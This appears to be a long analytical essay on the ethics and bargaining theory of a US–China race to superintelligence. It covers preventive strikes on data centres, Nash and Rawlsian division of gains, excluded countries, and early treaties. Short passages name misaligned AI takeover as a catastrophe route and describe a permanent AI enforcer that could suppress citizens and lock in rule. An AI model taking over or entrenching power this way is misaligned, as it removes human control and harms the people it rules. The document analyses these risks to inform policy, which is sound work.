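A state has no preferences of its own, so a payoff in these models has to represent the preferences of some person or group. Leaders have personal reasons to want AI sooner or later than their citizens do. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, a selfish person with five years to live should launch at a risk of 65 percent, while one with 60 years to live should wait until it is 13 percent. President Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73. Bostrom notes that old people also care about their grandchildren, but some leaders may want the glory of having built superintelligence.

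Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. It adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish developers might respond by launching earlier.

Leaders could lose everything in a defeat that most of their citizens would survive in reasonable comfort. If a ruler expects prison or death after a rival's victory, *v* is close to 0 for the ruler even if it is 0.8 for the public. The ruler would race at almost any risk, while the public would want to stop once the risk reached 11 percent. Democratic leaders can expect a safer retirement, but they may still value victory more than their voters do.

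Companies have other reasons to favour a race. Their owners can lose no more than they invested, however much harm an accident does to everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that OpenAI and other companies have opposed some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, by saying that such rules would hurt the United States in its race with China. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about the race comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The warnings could still be true, because a company can benefit from a real threat, but governments should check them against evidence from people who would not profit.

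Even if a country's payoff represented all its citizens fairly, it would leave out foreigners. Suppose two rivals have equal populations, and each population values its own side's victory at 1 and the other side's at *v*. If everyone counts equally, the two victories have the same average value, so a race that adds any risk of catastrophe is a mistake. Anyone making a moral case for racing therefore has to show that one side's victory would be better for the world.

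### May a state attack to prevent a danger?

An attack on a rival's AI project could be wrong even if it would benefit the attacker in Powell's model. Bombing a data centre would kill technicians, and perhaps people living nearby, who have not attacked anyone.

The philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the usual starting point for this question. Walzer argues that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to harm it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He thinks Israel met this test in June 1967. He rejects wars to preserve the balance of power, because a neighbour can grow stronger without intending to attack. The balance is also always shifting, so allowing such wars would give states a permanent excuse to fight.

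International law is stricter. The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers who accept self-defence against an imminent attack often cite the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster. After British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, Webster wrote that the need to act must be instant and overwhelming, with no other choice and no time to deliberate. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak. In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted that states may act alone against imminent threats but said they should take more distant ones to the Council. China and the United States can both veto the Council's decisions, so either could block it from authorising an attack on its own AI projects.

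Some people argue that a threat to a nation's existence should change these rules. Imminence matters mainly because it shows that a state has no other way to protect itself. If a finished superintelligence could disarm every rival, the last chance to stop it might come months before any attack was imminent, and a state that waited for the usual evidence would lose the ability to defend itself. Walzer gives this argument some support, since his test depends on how serious the threat is and what a state would lose by waiting, rather than on how soon the attack will come. In a 2002 essay against invading Iraq, he also wrote fairly favourably of the Osirak raid.

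The danger that AI will escape everyone's control supports a different argument for force. Katzke and Futerman quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that countries that have agreed to stop AI development should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Such an attack would be meant to protect everybody, including the people of the country it hit. But a government could make this argument honestly only if it had stopped its own dangerous research.

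The main difficulty for the argument from existence is evidence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the rival's project will succeed, a 50 percent chance that success would bring a decisive advantage, and a 50 percent chance that the rival would use that advantage for conquest. The chance of conquest is then 12.5 percent. A raid with a 40 percent chance of stopping the project would lower that chance by only five percentage points, and it would certainly kill people and risk nuclear war.

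The rival could use the same argument. If American superintelligence would threaten China's existence, China could claim a right to bomb American data centres as soon as the United States claimed a right to bomb Chinese ones. In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban objects that a general right of this kind makes war more likely, because each state has to fear that its rival will act on it first. He would allow a narrow exception against aggressive states that are acquiring weapons of mass destruction, but most governments think their enemies are aggressive.

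War must also be a last resort. A government that had refused inspections, or had never offered to share the gains of its own project, could hardly claim it had no alternative to bombing its rival. A settlement would make force easier to justify, because a state that breaks an agreement like MIRI's draft treaty has already consented to the penalties. Yudkowsky's proposal lacks this advantage when applied to a country that never signed an agreement.

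Spoiling a training run is much easier to defend than bombing a data centre, since it need not hurt anyone. Walzer suggested in 2006 that force short of war needs its own rules, somewhat more permissive than those for war. But if the sabotage could start a war between nuclear powers, the people who order it must weigh that danger.

### Would it be right to race against a worse regime?

The best moral argument for racing is that a worse regime may win and rule for ever. Past tyrannies could lose wars, and they depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. A regime with superintelligence might have no rivals left and need no human soldiers. If free countries held back, they would leave the future to whoever cared least about freedom. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

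The strength of this argument depends on whether the tyranny would last. Suppose humanity will survive for another 10,000 years, and a year under the rival is worth 0.2 of a year in freedom. If the rival rules throughout, *v* is 0.2 and racing is justified at any risk below 67 percent. If its rule collapses after 200 years, *v* for the whole future is 0.984, and the limit falls to 0.8 percent. Someone who counts only people now alive would still set *v* at 0.2, because none of them would outlive the regime without new medicine. Concern for future generations therefore weakens the case for racing against a temporary tyranny, but not against a permanent one.

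Aschenbrenner also argues that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. This addresses the worry that racing is reckless, but Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first and the United States would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would share human aims.

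Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the fullest case against racing. They argue mainly that racing is against a state's own interest, and they think the same reasons defeat the moral argument for it. They list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe: misaligned AI takes over, a small group misuses AI that obeys it, a frightened rival starts a war, many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse, or people gradually hand over power until they can't take it back. Making AI obedient solves only the first. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of happening, the total risk would be 23 percent. If racing doubled each chance, the total would be 41 percent. In the example, racing would then be better only if *v* were below 0.42.

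Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable models to study, so slowing down would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them. Laws and public debate take time, and more capable AI cannot speed them up very much.

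Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent their argument by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. At first, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 4, and one that holds back alone gets 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the added dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They then raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. The game is now a stag hunt, in which a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the one-third threshold is not an estimate. A supporter of racing could reject any of the three changes.

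Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too. The first example ignored this by assuming that a state that holds back always loses. Suppose instead that the rival will also hold back with probability *q*, and that each side then has an even chance of a safe victory. The highest risk at which racing is better is now 1 − *q* times its earlier value. For someone who sees the rival as a tyranny, this limit falls from 67 percent to 33 percent if *q* is 50 percent, and to 7 percent if *q* is 90 percent. So even someone who dreads the rival's victory should put a lot of effort into finding out whether the rival would hold back.

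## What would make a division fair, and when should it be fixed?

Two governments that decide not to race still have to agree on who gets what. In Forethought's example with even odds, both states prefer any split between 1:99 and 99:1 to a race. They could choose a split that reflects their power or one that reflects what each can fairly claim, and the two can be very different.

### What would bargaining power produce?

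In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) works out what two rational bargainers should expect. He measures each side's gain from its disagreement point, which is what it gets without a deal, and sets four conditions. The two should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are exactly alike, they should gain equally. Their choice should not change if deals they would not have chosen anyway are ruled out. It also should not depend on the units in which each side measures value. Nash proves that only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains.

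Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of taking 10,000 units, the loser keeps 1, and both states value resources by their logarithm. The race is then worth 3.2 points to the United States and 0.8 to China. If the United States gets *x* units in a deal, the product of the gains is

(log₁₀ *x* − 3.2) × (log₁₀(10,000 − *x*) − 0.8).

| US share : China's share | US gain | China's gain | Product |
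|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 1.45 |
| 58 : 42 | 0.56 | 2.82 | 1.59 |
| 78.5 : 21.5 | 0.69 | 2.53 | 1.76 |
| 90 : 10 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 1.66 |

The product is largest when the United States gets about 78.5 percent and China 21.5 percent. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real odds or how either government values resources. The United States, the favourite, does well because China expects to do so badly without a deal. Almost any deal is a huge gain for China, so a concession reduces that gain by only a small fraction, while it raises the smaller American gain by a larger fraction.

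With a 60 percent chance of winning, the United States would get 59 percent, and with a 90 percent chance it would get 88 percent. In this example, each state's share is close to its chance of winning the race. A government that expects to bargain on these terms can gain about one percent of everything by raising its chance of winning by one percentage point, so it has a strong reason to keep racing until it signs.

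Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, start from different conditions from Nash's and reach a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept. Here, that gives a split of 74 to 26. Dividing the surplus evenly, as in the earlier section on sharing, gives 58 to 42.

Nash's rule also favors the state more willing to take risks. Suppose the odds are even, but one state values every unit of resources equally while the other values resources by their logarithm. The first state then gets 86 percent, although it is no stronger, because it has less to fear from a failure to agree.

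### Can a better chance of conquest justify a larger share?

Nash described his solution as a "fair bargain", but he was writing about a special case in which neither side could affect the other's well-being without its consent. This applies to two traders who can keep their own goods if they fail to agree, but not to a state that may be conquered if negotiations fail.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls writes that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, because people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning. He criticises an example that the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite published in 1955. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano, and they spoil each other's music if they play at the same time. Matthew would rather both play than neither, while Luke prefers silence to the noise. Matthew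 can therefore threaten to play regardless of what Luke does, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thinks this is plainly wrong, and he cites the economist Amartya Sen for a similar objection to Nash's solution.

A strong state will reject a deal that ignores its strength, but the share it needs to accept a deal is much smaller than 78.5 percent. The United States in the example would do better with any share above 16 percent than by racing, so it would gain plenty from signing an equal split. It can use its strength to hold out for more, but a more equal deal is still possible.

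In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) tried to derive fair terms from self-interest alone. He lets the bargainers know who they are and what they own, but limits what they can count as their starting position. He rejects the economist James Buchanan's proposal to start from what would happen if nobody cooperated, an outcome that corresponds to Forethought's race. He also rejects the economist John Harsanyi's proposal to start from what each side could threaten. In Gauthier's view, nobody may start with gains made by making others worse off.

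Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that Gauthier compares a person's situation with what that person could have expected if the other party had been absent, so failing to help someone is different from harming them. By this standard, a leading state could keep the wealth that its own inventions produced, but it could not use its ability to conquer its rival to demand more.

Suppose the United States would have 2,000 units and China 500 if they developed separately in peace, and they would have 10,000 in total if they cooperated. Gauthier's bargaining rule, minimax relative concession, measures each party's concession as a fraction of what it could hope to gain, and makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. With two parties, this gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. The United States would get 62 percent, compared with 74 percent if an 80 percent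 chance of conquering China counted. It would still get more than half, but because of what it could have produced on its own rather than what it could have conquered.

Gauthier's principle lets a party make another worse off if it has to do so to avoid becoming worse off itself. In an AI race this exception could make the principle useless, since each rival could say that it must dominate or be dominated. Gauthier also argues that cooperation on other terms tends to be unstable, partly because it depends on differences in technology. Historically this is a good argument, since a weaker country that catches up will want to renegotiate. It is weakest against a winner with superintelligence, whose lead could be permanent.

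### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls and Harsanyi both ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position. For Harsanyi, a fair-minded person imagines having an equal chance of being anyone and picks the arrangement with the highest average well-being. Rawls has people choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides even the odds of ending up in each position, and they protect themselves against the worst outcome. They choose equal basic rights, and they allow inequalities of wealth and authority only if these benefit everyone, particularly the worst off.

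If the total is fixed and the two states have equal populations, Harsanyi's and Rawls's methods both lead to an equal split. They can disagree when inequality makes the total larger. Suppose two states can have 5,000 units each, or one can have 20,000 and the other 4,000. If each state's score is the base-10 logarithm of its units, the unequal deal raises the average score from 3.70 to 3.95, so Harsanyi would choose it. Rawls's rule, if applied to states, would reject it because the poorer state's score falls from 3.70 to 3.60. Both would accept a deal that gave one state 20,000 units and the other 5,500.

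Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that always guarding against the worst outcome, as the maximin rule requires, leads to absurd decisions. For example, nobody would take a good job in another city if they had to fly there, because the plane might crash. Rawls, who defended the rule, answered that it suits only unusual choices, in which people cannot estimate the odds, would be satisfied with what they can guarantee, and could not accept the worst outcome. A settlement on superintelligence comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Any estimate of who will win is a guess, half of an enormous total would satisfy most people, and permanent subjection would be intolerable.

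When neither of two powers knows which will win, Forethought compares them to people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that deals made under this uncertainty tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. But the longer paper calls the powers' veil only "partial", and it hides much less than Rawls's does.

| | Rival governments today | People behind Rawls's veil |
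|---|---|---|
| Which side they are on | Known | Unknown |
| Their chance of winning | Roughly estimated | Unknown |
| Their own attitude to risk | Known | Unknown |
| Their own values | Known | Unknown |
| Which generation they belong to | Known | Unknown |
| General facts about politics and economics | Known | Known |

Rawls points out that people behind a veil of ignorance cannot bargain in the usual sense, because none of them knows which terms would be to their own advantage, whereas the American and Chinese governments do know. Nash's rule gives the two governments equal shares if they have the same odds of winning and the same attitude to risk, but that fairness comes from the balance of power and disappears if the balance shifts. Early deals between equals are therefore likely to be fairer to the two sides than later ones, though uncertainty about who will win does not help people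 who have no chance of winning.

### Who is missing from the table?

Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people and Chinese about 17 percent. If everyone had an equal claim to the gains, the two countries together would get roughly a fifth, but a deal between them could divide everything. Rawls asked for less than equal shares worldwide. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he declined to extend his rule about inequality to relations between countries, and required richer peoples only to help poorer ones until they had decent institutions. Charles Beitz and other philosophers have argued that the rule should cover the whole world. A deal between two rivals need not include even Rawls's weaker duty.

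Forethought defends early deals partly by arguing that they benefit everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. That is true when people insure their own houses. It isn't true if the signatories divide something that belongs to others, or if other people were safer while the signatories were enemies. Small countries can sometimes play two great powers against each other, as Egypt did in the 1950s when it sought aid from both Washington and Moscow.

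Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in three stages between 1772 and 1795. The first partition helped avoid a war between Austria and Russia, because Austria could take Polish land to balance Russian gains elsewhere. It was a success by the standards of the bargaining models, since all three powers did better than they would have by fighting, but the partitions left the Poles without a state for 123 years.

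Some countries that a deal between the United States and China might leave out still have bargaining power. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, for example, could demand a share in return for continuing to supply both sides with chip-making machines, chips and memory. Their influence will shrink if the two powers learn to make these products themselves, so they have a reason to bargain early.

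Ordinary citizens could lose from a settlement even if their government does well. Once AI has removed a government's need for workers and soldiers, competition with foreign rivals may be one of its last practical reasons to keep the population prosperous and loyal, because a ruler who impoverishes the country weakens it against its enemies. A stable settlement would remove that reason too. If the leaders also agreed not to support each other's domestic opponents, a dispossessed population would have nobody to turn to for help.

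Monarchs have made such agreements before. In 1820 Russia, Austria and Prussia claimed a joint right to suppress revolutions, and in 1849 the Russian army helped the Austrian emperor crush the Hungarian uprising. An AI enforcer built to keep the peace could suppress uprisings without relying on conscripts, who might refuse to fight. If it were instructed to preserve the governments that signed the deal, it would protect them from their own people, but if it were instructed to stop only attacks across borders, citizens would remain free to overthrow their rulers.

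### One ruler for ever

As the earlier section on enforcement described, a series of agreements might leave a single AI system in control of all military force. This would end wars between states and races for military power. It would also be the most extreme form of lock-in, because an AI does not grow old and no outside army would exist to challenge it. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year lasts 100 years on average. If an AI enforcer reduced that chance to 0.01 percent, the average would be 10,000 years.

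An enforcer with a monopoly of force could still leave religion, art, family life and most politics alone, much as a good police force does. But the people who wrote its rules would decide how far it did so. Mistakes in those rules would also be much harder to correct than mistakes in an ordinary constitution, because protecting the enforcer from corruption would also make it hard to reform.

Forethought prefers a division between two powers to rule by one, partly because a single autocrat could impose one set of values that no one could escape. Two systems would let people compare results and might let them leave. The two powers could also make moral trades, in which each gives way on something it cares little about. For example, one might end factory farming if the other left certain star systems untouched.

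This argument from moral diversity works only if the two systems that divide the future learn from each other or trade, or if securing one good half matters more than adding a second. Suppose the two systems are equally likely to be the better one. If one rules everywhere, there is an even chance that the whole future goes well, and if each rules half, half of it is certain to go well. On average, the same share of the future goes well either way. Two tyrannies that sealed their borders would provide very little of this diversity.

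People not yet born would have to live under whatever the two powers fixed. Rawls noticed that his veil of ignorance does not fully protect them, because the people behind it know they are all alive at the same time and could agree to save nothing for their successors. He therefore adds that the people behind the veil must choose a rule they would want earlier generations to have followed too. Few people today would want the rulers of 1500 to have fixed the ownership of everything for ever, which is a good reason not to fix it for people in 2500.

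### The case for signing early

Rivals can insure each other only before they know who has won, and Forethought makes a similar argument about moral questions. For example, Ava thinks her resources could do a hundred times more good if a certain moral theory is correct, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is. Ben does not care whether it is correct. Each will have 50 units of resources either way.

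| | Ava's units | Ben's units | Value to Ava | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a trade | 50 in either case | 50 in either case | 545 | 50 |
| With a trade | 100 if the theory is correct, 44 if not | 0 if the theory is correct, 56 if not | 1,040 | 50.4 |

The trade makes both Ava and Ben better off, but it is possible only while they don't know whether the theory is correct. Forethought suggests that a future AI they both trust could decide this. But moral questions rarely have answers that everyone accepts, so Ava and Ben would mostly be betting on which AI they chose and how they worded the question.

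The example also shows why someone might prefer to wait. If the theory is correct, Ben ends up with nothing in the very situation where resources can do the most good. He may come to think that he should have cared about this from the start, and conclude that he reasoned badly. A person who buys fire insurance and has no fire, by contrast, has lost money but has not made a mistake. Forethought accepts that many early deals could involve mistakes like Ben's. It compares them to long employment contracts, which children may not sign because they do not yet understand what they would be giving up.

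Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. They do not know what resources in space are worth, which of them people will want, or whether some future AI systems will have interests of their own. Advanced AI might help them find out within a few years, so they could learn a great deal by waiting a short time.

### Two deals made in ignorance

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Fifteen months later, Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the non-Christian world between them along a line in the Atlantic. They had almost no idea what they were dividing. Columbus thought he had reached Asia, and nobody at the talks had a map of the Americas. Portugal later found that its side of the line included part of Brazil.

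This early deal was fairly successful for the two signatories. They had been at war as recently as 1479, and both could accept the line partly because neither knew which side held more wealth. But their ignorance also caused trouble. The treaty did not say where the line ran on the far side of the globe, so they quarrelled over the Spice Islands until Portugal paid Spain to drop its claim in 1529. Portuguese settlers also moved far beyond the line in South America, and the two countries replaced the treaty in 1750.

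Tens of millions of people already lived in the Americas, and neither king asked them. Waiting might not have helped them much, because better-informed kings would probably have ignored them too. But moral opinion began to change. In 1550, when Spain had already destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, Spanish scholars debated before a royal council whether the conquests were just.

The 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas never became permanent because France, England and the Netherlands refused to respect it, and nobody could stop them from breaking the Spanish and Portuguese monopoly by force. A settlement enforced by superintelligence might not let excluded parties do this, so a similar mistake could last much longer.

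Russia's vouchers show what can happen after an equal division. In the 1990s, most Russians cheaply sold the vouchers that gave them a share of the national wealth. Forethought blames hyperinflation and people's unfamiliarity with the stock market, and warns that the wealthy and well-connected might likewise be the first to understand what claims on space are worth. But the vouchers explain only part of Russia's inequality. In 1995 the government also gave a few bankers control of large oil and metal companies in return for loans, and it would have done so even if every citizen had kept their voucher.

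It can be rational for a poor person to sell a valuable claim for very little. Suppose someone who values resources by their logarithm has 1 unit and a claim with a 10 percent chance of paying 999 more. The claim is worth about 100 units on average, but this person would sell it for one. The same risk aversion that makes a sharing deal so attractive to two great powers also lets a rich buyer get a poor person's claim for a small fraction of its average value. Teaching people what their claims are worth would not solve this, because they would also need enough to live on while they waited.

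### What needs to be settled now?

The insurance argument is a reason to settle a question early only if waiting would reveal who has won. This applies to the shares of the two great powers, but mostly not to how distant galaxies should be divided among individuals or which moral theory should guide the far future. Governments could fix a ratio between themselves early and leave the other questions open, which would provide most of the insurance and still allow time for reflection. Forethought is similarly most enthusiastic about sharing between great powers, and would introduce other early deals gradually and with safeguards.

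One safeguard is to cap the share of future resources that anyone may commit in advance, for example at 10 percent. A cap limits the harm a bad deal can do, and even a small commitment can secure much of the benefit. Suppose two states with even odds agree to split 1,000 of the 10,000 units equally, and the winner takes the other 9,000. The winner then gets 9,500 and the loser gets 500. With logarithmic values, this gamble is worth as much to each state as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 under the original gamble and 5,000 under a full equal split.

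The cap also leaves much less incentive to race than no deal would, because it cuts the difference between winning and losing from 4 points to 1.3. This assumes states are as cautious as logarithmic utility implies. A state that values every unit equally would still have 90 percent of its original incentive to race, and a government that fears conquest more than poverty would also want military guarantees.

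Forethought also suggests a test of understanding for anyone who wants to make an early deal. Such a test might have protected some Russian voucher holders, but someone would have to decide what counts as good judgement, and a strict test would stop many sensible people from insuring themselves. Presidents negotiating a deal between their countries also seem unlikely to take one.

A rule for voiding bad deals is more practical. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake. Forethought would go further and let judges, perhaps with AI assistance, cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. The judges would have to distinguish real mistakes from the complaints of people who simply lost.

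Between states, this distinction would be very hard to draw. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty that a state obtained by threatening illegal force, and a state that accepted 21.5 percent because it feared conquest could claim its treaty was obtained this way. The winner would also look for grounds to cancel, since it would have the most to gain. A 20 percent chance that judges would void an equal split and send both sides back to the original race would reduce the deal's value to each side from 5,000 units to about 2,290. Voiding rules therefore suit deals between individuals, who have courts above them, much better than a treaty between great powers.

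Expiry dates prevent a bad division from lasting for ever, but they also give each side a reason to race for a stronger position before the next talks (see the section on enforcement). Governments could weaken this incentive by giving different parts of a settlement different lifetimes, so that each side would have less to fear from the next negotiation. For example, a promise not to conquer each other and a guaranteed minimum share could be permanent, while rules about particular technologies or parts of space could lapse after 20 years.

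Minimum protections also avoid much of the danger of deciding too early, because people can agree on what to forbid long before they agree on an ideal future. Almost nobody wants a sadistic dictator who never dies, or a world where people cannot leave the society they were born into. A settlement could rule these out and leave the rest to later generations.

The first Geneva Convention began with a private citizen's proposal. In 1859 the Swiss businessman Henry Dunant saw wounded soldiers left without help after the battle of Solferino, and he later wrote a book proposing rules for their care. Five people in Geneva took up the idea, and twelve states signed a convention in 1864. Governments that have to write a settlement quickly may similarly borrow from a draft that outsiders prepared years earlier, which is a reason to start drafting now.

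Guaranteeing every person a minimum income would cost little compared with total output. In Forethought's example, the two states' combined resources grow 500-fold. If world output grew as much, a tenth of it divided equally would give every person about $730,000 a year, or 50 times the present average. People should be free to spend each payment as they like, but not to sell their claims to future payments, to avoid repeating what happened in Russia. Neither government should be able to stop the payments alone, so that people are protected from their own leaders. This would require both governments to let the enforcer protect citizens as well as borders, and leaders who want unrestricted power at home will resist it most.
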